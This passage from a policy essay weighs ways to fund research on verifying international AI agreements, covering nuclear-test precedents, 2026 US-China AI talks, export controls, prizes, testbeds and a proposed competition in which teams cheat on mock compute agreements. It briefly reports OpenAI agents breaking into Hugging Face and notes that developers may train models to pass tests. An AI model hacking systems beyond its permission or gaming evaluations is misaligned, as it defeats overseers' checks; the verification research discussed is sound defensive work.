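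The Joint Verification Experiment is the clearest case of research removing a particular objection. It gave sceptical American officials and senators evidence they were prepared to accept. But it took place because Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev already wanted an agreement, and some experts doubted that it was technically necessary. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found in 1988 that the seismic record was consistent with Soviet compliance. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty took effect, so the Americans never used the new rules to measure a Soviet explosion.

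A fund could therefore pay for excellent work that is never used, as happened with the Trilateral Initiative. It could reduce this risk by choosing methods with several possible uses. For example, a sensor that detects tampering with computer equipment would be useful to an auditor, a bank or a treaty inspector. A device for checking one particular limit on training would be useless if governments chose a different limit.

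### Where the comparison with AI fails

Amodo names Project Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment as models for AI verification. Both are good precedents for organising research, but AI differs from nuclear testing in ways that affect what would work.

An underground explosion sends seismic waves into other countries, and the government responsible cannot block them. A training run sends out no comparable signal, so verifying an AI agreement would depend more on cooperation from the inspected country.

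Software is also easy to copy, so inspectors who watch an operator delete a model cannot know whether a copy survives elsewhere. They don't have this problem when they watch workers dismantle a warhead. The ease of copying is one reason Harack and colleagues concentrate on chips, which are physical objects and therefore easier to control than data or algorithms.

Nuclear test sites were few and had no ordinary customers, but the chips that could train a forbidden model are commercial goods, also used to answer customers' questions, help design medicines and forecast the weather. Inspectors therefore cannot simply ban the chips or treat their presence as suspicious.

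In 1988 the American and Soviet governments could admit foreign scientists to their own test grounds, but private companies own many of the sites that AI inspectors would need to visit. An American president who promised Chinese inspectors access to a private data centre would need the owner's consent or a law compelling access. The owner would have to protect its customers' data and its own methods from American competitors as well as from China. Companies therefore have to take part in joint testing, even if they do not pay for or control it.

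Two differences from nuclear testing make cooperation on AI easier. Both sides can read all of the checking software and compile their own copy. They can also repeat many AI experiments with a few chips, whereas repeating the Joint Verification Experiment would have required another nuclear explosion. Independent replication may therefore be the easiest place to start with AI, although it was the hardest option for measuring nuclear explosions on site.

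### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue shortly before a summit in Washington in September 2026. At the summit they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They have not agreed on a name for the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", Donald Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese State Council announcing an "AI Dialogue". Both announcements describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

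The incident channel is the more practical of the two. If AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, American officials could try to assure Beijing that it was not a deliberate attack. But Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was preparing to propose an emergency notification system by early October.

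A notification is also only a claim, and the channel includes no way for the receiving government to check it. Research on logs that AI agents cannot alter would help, because one government could then show the other a reliable record of what its agents had done.

Bessent went a little further on 10 November, saying that the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging practices might teach each side how the other looks for dangerous abilities, but it would not show whether either country's developers follow those practices. To check that, the other side would need to see real tests or repeat them.

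Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The next day Trump announced that they had agreed to "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

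Bessent later said that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but the American broadcaster VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Harack and colleagues consider rules on AI in weapons among the hardest to verify.

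Neither government has agreed to slow down. The dialogue contains no commitment to do so, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Trump has said the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, and after the Shenzhen meeting he said "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). In the same article, the Chinese economist Cui Fan says Washington seems to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological lead. If officials in Beijing share that view, they will suspect that any limit on training is meant to preserve that lead.

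Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. His forecast is plausible, but it is weaker as an argument against research. The Group of Scientific Experts began work in 1976, 18 years before the start of the negotiations that used its results.

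### Export controls and shared experiments

American controls on exporting advanced chips to China affect which experiments the two countries can share. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can obtain under licence, according to TechRadar. Researchers used it in the recent experiments on reading a chip's power supply, and Amodo is using it in its pilot. Chinese scientists could therefore repeat some of this work on the same hardware, although Trump said on 20 November that he wanted China to receive only "older chips" and would accept it receiving none.

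Remote access is becoming harder. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and the Chinese government objected. A new restriction on China's access to AI chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Depending on how the department applies its rules, Chinese researchers might need an exemption to log in to a Western test cluster. Trump also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, which could complicate plans for a neutral data centre in a third country.

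The controls may help verification, because a country with fewer advanced chips has fewer to hide. But they also encourage China to design its own chips, which Bessent says it is trying to do. Measurements on Nvidia chips may not apply to Chinese ones, whose power use and software differ. An agreement would have to cover both, so researchers will eventually need Chinese hardware as much as China needs American hardware. A government that wants reliable checks could exempt a few dozen chips in a guarded laboratory from the controls, far too few to train a frontier model.

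### The network of AI institutes

Friendly governments already cooperate on testing. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They planned to share research, hold joint tests and agree on how to interpret the results. The members have since renamed the network to emphasise measurement and evaluation.

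In a pilot in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined the same downloadable model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They found that small differences in method could change the scores. Rivals would need to know this before they compared tests, because otherwise each might mistake a difference in method for cheating.

China was not a founding member of the network. The network can set standards for its members, but Chinese officials have little reason to accept standards they had no part in writing. Adding China might not solve the problem, since the other members would probably share less. The network could instead publish its methods and invite Chinese institutes to repeat a few tests, without giving them a vote or access to confidential results.

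Outside audits in the United States will not fill the gap. At a White House meeting on 3 December, the six companies that signed the September accord promised to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an account of the official statement by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. An auditor chosen and paid by an American company might reassure American customers, but a Chinese official would want to know who could check the auditor.

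### Research that rivals could share

The safest research to share makes a check more reliable without helping anyone train a more capable model. Work on seals and sampling fits that description better than work on evaluation. Each government should also consider whether the research would help the other cheat and whether it requires restricted chips.

| Research | What each side could share | What it could keep secret | Remaining risk |
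|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling and records | Mathematics, code and methods for detecting altered logs | The records themselves | Low, since much of the mathematics is already public |
| Seals and enclosures | Designs and samples for the other side to attack | Where it uses them at sensitive sites | Attackers learn how to defeat the seals |
| Power and network sensors | Sensor designs and readings from public models on older chips | Readings from working data centres | Spies could use similar sensors to steal models |
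| Evaluation methods | Scoring rules and tests on downloadable models | Questions about weapons and results for unreleased models | Developers train their models to pass |
| Incident reports | Definitions, report formats and practice drills | Details of vulnerabilities until companies repair them | False or misleading reports |

Sampling and seals are the best place to begin. An American and a Chinese team could each build a sealed box around an ordinary computer, exchange ten copies, and spend six months trying to open the other team's boxes without leaving a trace. They would publish which seals failed and improve the design together. The exercise would involve no AI models, restricted chips or company secrets, yet almost every scheme for checking computing power depends on being able to detect tampering.

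Evaluation could come next, using models that anyone can download. Testers in both countries could run the same questions on the same model and explain any difference in their scores. They would learn how reliable the tests are without either side opening its unreleased models to the other. The teams could publish the method but withhold half of the questions until the trial ends, so that developers can't train on them.

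Joint work on sensors is more likely to expose secrets, but using older chips and public models would limit what either side could learn about the other. Each side would build its own sensor and measure a known workload, then they would exchange equipment and measure the same workload again. If the readings differed, the teams would have to find out whether the cause was a mistake, a difference between chips or tampering. It would make sense to try the sensors in a working data centre only after several successful rounds.

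The two governments could share the cost without new verification technology. Harack and colleagues think agreements to pool resources can already be verified, because a common institution can show its members how it spends their money. If a joint fund were too difficult politically, each government could pay its own team to work from the same published plan. The teams would still have to meet to exchange equipment, and both governments would have to let them publish any failures.

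## Grants, prizes, contracts and shared test facilities

A fund could pay for theory, engineering and security testing, but a single set of conditions would suit very little of this work. A mathematician studying how AI agents might deceive one another mostly needs time. An engineer building a recorder for a data centre's network needs a customer who knows exactly what the recorder has to do. American and Chinese teams that tried to open each other's sealed boxes would need equipment and skilled attackers.

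### Grants, programme managers and contracts

Open grants suit questions whose answers nobody can describe in advance. Researchers propose the question and the method, and the funder pays whether or not they succeed. The Alignment Project gives grants of £50,000 to £1 million this way. A funder can also give grants within a larger plan. ARIA, the British agency for ambitious research, lists more than 15 theory projects in its Safeguarded AI programme. It intended their results to contribute to one dissertation-length definition of languages for describing AI systems and their safety requirements.

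Grants are less suitable when many parts have to fit into one machine. *Faster AI diffusion through hardware-based verification*, an essay in an Institute for Progress collection, warns that disconnected academic grants would produce slow, scattered work with little relevance to the newest hardware. It instead proposes a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to build a prototype that industry would turn into a product. The essay's author helped design the sealed chip enclosure it favours, so is not a neutral judge of where the money should go.

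The essay offers two ways to run the programme. Under the first, which DARPA uses, a technical manager pays competing teams, compares their progress and moves money to the best. Under the second, a nonprofit called a focused research organisation hires one team for a fixed period to reach a set goal. Competing teams can try several ideas at once, while a single team can usually work faster because its members do not have to coordinate across institutions.

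A technical manager can also stop work that no longer makes sense. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a nonprofit to develop the machine learning part of Safeguarded AI. It had paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. Shortly before the deadline, the programme director, David Dalrymple, concluded that ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to fund. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalls telling a colleague he would probably choose no winner. The colleague asked why they didn't stop at once, and the chief executive agreed to stop. ARIA moved the £18 million to other parts of the programme.

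A committee that had promised to rank the proposals would have found this much harder. But the applicants lost weeks or months of work, and the decision depended heavily on one person's forecast. A fund that lets a manager make such a decision alone should publish the manager's reasons and compensate teams for the cost of preparing proposals.

Contracts suit devices that engineers can already specify. The network recorder that Cankaya and colleagues designed, for instance, has run only in simulation, far below the speed of a real data-centre link. A fund could order ten recorders that work at full speed and pay the builder in stages as they pass agreed tests. The main danger is a bad specification, because the builder may meet the contract's terms and still deliver a device that is useless to the inspector.

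Even a good contractor may finish late. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (March 2026) sought a partner to design, build and run an arena for competitions between AI agents. The agency planned to open the arena in the third quarter of 2026, but it is now due in early 2027.

### What prizes have achieved

A prize suits a goal that the funder can state and judge without knowing how anyone will reach it. The funder pays only for success, so the competitors bear the cost of failure. This affects who takes part:

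a team gains by entering if its chance of winning × the prize > its cost of entering

If ten equally good teams compete for a $1 million prize, each can expect to win $100,000 on average. A team that can write its software for $50,000 will enter, but one that needs $500,000 of hardware will stay out unless it values the publicity or expects to sell the result.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reduced this problem by giving out money in stages. Over two years, teams built systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. The prizes totaled $29.5 million (DARPA, 2024). Of that, $8.5 million was for the final round, including a first prize of $4 million (DARPA, 2025). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI helped with entry costs by each giving $350,000 in credits for their models, or $50,000 per finalist, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health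 care*.

The organisers planted flaws and scored the teams on finding and repairing them. In the 2024 semifinal, the teams found 22 of 59 and repaired 15. In the 2025 final, they found 54 of 70 and repaired 43, taking an average of 45 minutes per repair, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. Elsewhere, DARPA gives higher rates for the final, with 86 per cent found and 68 per cent repaired. Both percentages match a total of 63 flaws, so the agency probably excluded seven.

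The teams also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, which is better evidence that the systems were useful. The commercial models inside the systems improved a great deal between the two rounds, so some of the progress would have happened without a competition, and the results do not show how much the prize money achieved.

The ZPrize competitions were smaller but closer to AI verification. They paid out more than $4 million for faster ways to prove that a computation was correct without revealing its contents. According to the Institute for Progress, average speeds rose between 2.3 and 11.3 times across categories, with a gain of up to 150 times in one. The same gains would cut the earlier estimate of 18 days to prove a single AI answer to about a day and a half at 11.3 times the speed, or about three hours at 150 times. That would still be far too slow for routine checks, but fast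 enough for a few important ones.

The best historical evidence comes from the Royal Agricultural Society's annual competitions in England from 1839 to 1939, which Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas studied in *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012). Prizes attracted more competitors and led to better patents. The effect was clearest when the society chose its prize categories by strict rotation, which guards against organisers choosing fields that were already advancing. Medals worked particularly well, so prestige may matter as much as money. Only part of the increase came from inventors moving from other subjects.

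Rethink Priorities, a research group, looked for studies of prizes for reaching a set goal and found only this one that established a causal effect on patents. In *Innovation inducement prizes*, the economist Heidi Williams also describes the evidence as very thin. Challenge Works (2026), which runs prizes, acknowledges that systematic evidence is still emerging, partly because every prize is different. A fund has good reason to try prizes, but little basis for expecting them to outperform grants.

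### Promising to buy a vaccine

A funder can also make an advance market commitment, which is a promise to buy a product before anyone has made it. The largest test was for the pneumococcal vaccine, which protects against a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, and the vaccine alliance Gavi launched the scheme in 2009.

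Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, explain how it worked. Manufacturers signed ten-year contracts to supply the vaccine for no more than $3.50 a dose. Each also received a share of the $1.5 billion, as an extra payment on its early doses, based on how much it promised to make:

manufacturer's share = doses promised per year / 200 million × $1.5 billion

In the first round, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, which secured each of them $225 million. The funding was deliberately tied to production capacity because, if Gavi had simply paid extra for each dose, a single manufacturer could have produced slowly and still eventually collected all the money.

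By 2016 countries were receiving more than 160 million doses of the pneumococcal vaccine a year. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine has saved 700,000 lives, but they say nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment. They compared it with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought at about the same time without such a commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. This is useful evidence, although the two vaccines may have differed in other ways, and the three economists helped design the scheme.

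Gavi's final evaluation, based partly on interviews with 71 experts, found that the commitment increased supply and probably led to higher coverage, but found no evidence that it accelerated the development of new vaccines. The commitment also did little to create price competition, and there were serious shortages in the first three or four years.

Médecins Sans Frontières is harsher in its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020). It points out that 82 per cent of the money went to Pfizer and GSK, which were already developing their vaccines, and only 5 per cent to the first manufacturer from a developing country, the Serum Institute of India. It also complains that the designers set the price without adequate information about costs. Kremer and colleagues reply that offering too little is worse than offering too much, because a company might refuse to take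 part and children would go without the vaccine. But they concede that at least one of the two companies would probably have accepted a lower price.

The scheme worked best at expanding production of something that was nearly ready. The equivalent in AI would be a tamper-evident sensor that works in the laboratory but nobody makes in quantity. A fund might promise an extra $1,500 for each of the first 20,000 sensors that pass an agreed test. It would have to set aside $30 million, but it would pay nothing if every sensor failed.

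A promise of this size would do little to advance a distant goal such as a trustworthy AI inspector. Kremer and colleagues think commitments for distant goals could bring larger benefits, but should supplement direct research funding. They also favour making users pay part of the price, because a device can pass a technical test and still be useless in practice. Gavi's countries already had children to vaccinate, but no treaty yet requires anyone to install a sensor for AI verification, so governments would need to promise to equip their own data centres, at least at first.

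### Testbeds and small prizes

The Institute for Progress designed a set of facilities and competitions for its proposed consortium of government, industry and philanthropies. The design starts with hardware because few verification teams can afford advanced AI chips. One server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a prototyping cluster costs perhaps tens of millions.

A testbed spreads this cost among many teams. The think tank wants AI and cloud companies to lend or donate hardware, and it wants the consortium and its partners to agree on what to install. Researchers could then attach sensors, change the software, tamper with the equipment and break it. They can't do this with chips rented from an ordinary cloud company, which has other customers to protect.

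Small prizes would need no shared hardware, since the organisers would only publish a problem and pay anyone who solved it. The think tank suggests two subjects: faster mathematical proofs, and identifying what a chip is doing from readings such as power use and temperature. The second may be trivial when the operator is honest, so the think tank wants prizes to reward methods that work even when the operator deliberately disguises the chip's activity.

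US law allows federal agencies to run prize competitions with private money and nonprofit partners, but forbids them from giving donors special consideration in return. An international fund would need to write an equivalent rule into its own contracts.

### A competition that pays teams to cheat

The most ambitious design is a competition in which teams make pretend agreements about their computing and then try to break them. It has seven steps:

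1. The consortium asks frontier developers and governments which agreements they might want in future.
2. It invites teams from national AI institutes, companies and other organisations.
3. Each team submits a verification system. Judges and expert attackers look for weaknesses on paper and select the best systems.
4. Companies contribute hardware for several small clusters, perhaps with help from philanthropies.
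5. Each team takes full control of one cluster, using less than about a megawatt of power, and runs real AI work on it.
6. The teams enter into a series of mock agreements. One might allow them to answer questions with a model but not to train one.
7. Prizes go to teams that break an agreement without getting caught, and to teams that prove another has broken one.

Each team would also have a budget to develop verification equipment. A team could install anything it liked on its own cluster, and on another team's cluster if both teams agreed. Lucid Computing, the start-up with the H100 testbed, is among those developing the idea.

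The competition would measure how often breaches go undetected. This rate is hidden in real agreements because a state that cheats successfully keeps quiet, but a team in the competition has to reveal its breach to collect the prize. If the teams attempted 40 breaches and their rivals missed ten, the miss rate would be 25 per cent. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 13 to 41 per cent, so the organisers would need many rounds to compare two systems with confidence.

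If false accusations carried no penalty, teams could accuse everyone and hope to be right occasionally. Two teams might also agree that one would cheat and the other expose it, then share the prize. The organisers could reduce both problems by charging teams for failed accusations and by secretly picking some of the cheating teams at random.

Some rules would be far harder to check than others. The think tank suggests a ban on answering questions about making viruses more dangerous, and a rule that teams may do one type of training only if the purpose is to make a model safer. It says the training rule may be impossible to verify, even in principle, because it depends on the team's purpose. A competition could establish whether the rule can be verified before diplomats spend years negotiating it.

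Attackers also have to examine each system on paper because a live contest would miss some forms of cheating. Contestants would not blackmail an employee or hide a malicious component in a chip factory to win a prize. The Institute for Progress acknowledges that no mock competition can match what a powerful state would attempt under a real agreement. If a system withstands the contest, that would therefore be a reason to let government experts attack it next.

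ARIA has commissioned something similar for a different problem. In its arena, AI agents will run small businesses that trade, make payments and operate machines. Some teams will try to run the businesses well, while others will earn rewards for exposing weaknesses, according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*. The prize pool is several million pounds, and anyone in the world can enter. Milton's company, Amodo, is one of the builders. The arena will not test checks on training runs, but its organisers will learn how to score attackers and defenders fairly, and a verification fund could copy what works.

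### A data centre built for checking

A sensor, a sealed enclosure and a set of re-run computations might each work separately but fail together, because one slows the others down or leaves a gap that none of them covers. The Institute for Progress therefore recommends building a pilot data centre that runs all the checks at once on work like a frontier developer's, at an acceptable cost.

The consortium would first agree on a complete design with AI companies, cloud companies and nonprofits. The think tank expects to need several pilots before one works properly. Early pilots would probably cover finished models answering questions, since training is harder to re-run. American intelligence agencies and other skilled attackers would look for ways to evade the checks.

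The think tank gives no price, but 20 racks at $3 million each would cost $60 million, excluding the building, electricity and verification equipment. It also advises against combining this project with a data centre designed for maximum security, because equipment that lets inspectors see more may give spies new ways in.

### Dividing $100 million a year

This worked example of the trade-offs uses illustrative figures that don't come from any of the proposals. A grant or a small prize costs $500,000, a managed programme $10 million a year, a server $300,000, a rack $3 million and a one-year training place $100,000. A team of attackers costs $3 million, in line with the £2 million to £3 million that ARIA offered one team to test security software, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026).

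| Use (illustrative) | $10 million a year | $100 million a year | $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and managed programmes | $4 million: 8 grants | $35 million: 50 grants and one programme | $300 million: 500 grants and five programmes |
| Testbed | $2 million: five servers and upkeep | $20 million: five racks, staff and power | $300 million: a pilot data centre |
| Adversarial testing | $2 million: one small team | $15 million: five teams | $150 million: 50 teams, or fewer larger ones |
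| Prizes and promises to buy | $0.5 million: one small prize | $10 million: eight small prizes and $6 million towards a mock-agreement competition | $120 million: $20 million for competitions and $100 million set aside for purchases |
| Training | $0.5 million: 5 places | $10 million: 100 places | $80 million: 800 places |
| Administration | $1 million | $10 million | $50 million |

The fund in the middle column supports safety research as well as verification, so it would employ fewer verification specialists than the $110 million programme costed earlier. Its testbed of five racks is small but useful, providing 260 rack-weeks a year. If 20 of the grants and all five teams of attackers needed hardware, each could have a rack for about ten weeks.

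Cutting the testbed would free $20 million, enough for another 40 grants, but it would leave those 25 groups with nowhere to work. Buying each group a server would cost $7.5 million and still wouldn't let them test equipment meant for a whole rack, while buying each a rack would cost $75 million. In practice, most would fall back on simulations, and the attackers would have little to attack. Teams would also report results from different machines, making it hard to tell whether one method was better than another or had merely run on more convenient hardware.

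A fund with $10 million can't afford a server rack on top of its other expenses. It would do best to focus on one or two problems that need only a few servers, such as reading power supplies or detecting altered logs, and to borrow larger machines when companies or governments will lend them.

With $1 billion, the main constraint would be a shortage of qualified people. Five hundred grants a year is more than half the number of applications that the Alignment Project received in its first round, so the fund would have to accept many weaker proposals or attract researchers from other fields. It should therefore increase its training budget a few years before it increases its grants. There may also be fewer than 50 good teams of attackers in the world. The extra money would be most useful for the pilot data centre, which smaller funds could not build.

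### Ownership, publication and replication

The fund's contracts should specify in advance who will own any inventions. In DARPA's challenge, teams could accept prizes only if they agreed to release their systems. ZPrize also made all its entries public. Public release is a sensible default for verification software, since a rival government won't trust code it can't read.

A hardware company may refuse to take part if it has to give away a valuable product. As a compromise, the fund could let the company keep its patents and sell the device, provided that it publishes the full design and lets any government or auditor build copies for verification without paying a fee. Some companies will still refuse. But without these terms, a company that controls the only approved sensor could raise the price, or stop supplying a country when its own government tells it to, and an agreement that relies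 on the sensor could collapse.

Openness also helps developers find mistakes. The essay on chip enclosures argues that security engineers have learned to build in the open so that many people can test a design. Milton also wants early development to be public, but thinks later test attacks need the skills of national security agencies, which rarely publish what they find.

A fund could disclose that a weakness exists without immediately releasing instructions for exploiting it. Researchers would publish designs, test plans and overall results immediately, including failures. They could withhold attack instructions for up to 90 days while engineers repaired the device, in addition to the shorter review for trade secrets. If nobody can repair a weakness, for example because it lies in chips that companies have already installed, the fund should still announce that the method is unsafe to rely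 on.

Replication needs its own budget, because few researchers build a career on repeating other people's experiments. The $100 million fund could choose ten of its 50 grants each year and pay a second team $100,000 to repeat each grant's main result on the testbed. That would cost $1 million, as much as two ordinary grants. The fund should choose partly at random, so that every grantee has a reason to keep good records, and partly by which results auditors or governments intend to use.

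### Speed and measures of success

Slow awards do more damage in AI than in most fields. If the length of task that models can complete doubles at a steady rate, it will grow between the application and the final result by:

growth = 2^(months elapsed / doubling time in months)

The Alignment Project announced its winners just over five months after its deadline. A one-year study of AI hacking that followed such a wait would end about 17 months after the deadline. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as the Paris Peace Forum cites, models would by then complete tasks about 12 times as long. If the funder decided in two months and the study took six, the tasks would be only about three times as long.

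ARIA's Scaling Trust programme accepts applications at any time, reviews them quarterly and awards £100,000 to £3 million for projects of three to 18 months. It may make no awards in a given quarter or close the call early. This protects it from funding weak proposals to meet a target but leaves applicants less certain. Before the main programme, ARIA also funded exploratory projects that finished within three months.

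A fund could decide on small evaluation grants within weeks, using two or three reviewers, and keep its slower procedure for hardware and large programmes. Hardware grants can take longer because a seal that resists tools and chemicals this year will probably resist them next year, whatever AI models can do by then. The fund could also let grantees switch to a newer model without asking permission, as long as they record the change.

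Papers are a poor measure of success for much of this work, because a method can attract hundreds of citations without anyone ever relying on it. A fund could instead track:

- how much time and money attackers need to defeat a method, and whether the cost rises with each version;
- how often the method misses violations or raises false alarms when an unfamiliar team runs it;
- how much it slows down the data centre or adds to its costs;
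- how many auditors, institutes or companies use it without a subsidy;
- how many of the people it trained still work on safety or verification three years later.

Any of these can mislead if it becomes a target. Researchers could make a method look strong by hiring weak attackers, just as a developer can make a model look safe by setting easy tests. The fund should therefore choose and pay the attackers itself, and give them a bonus when they succeed.
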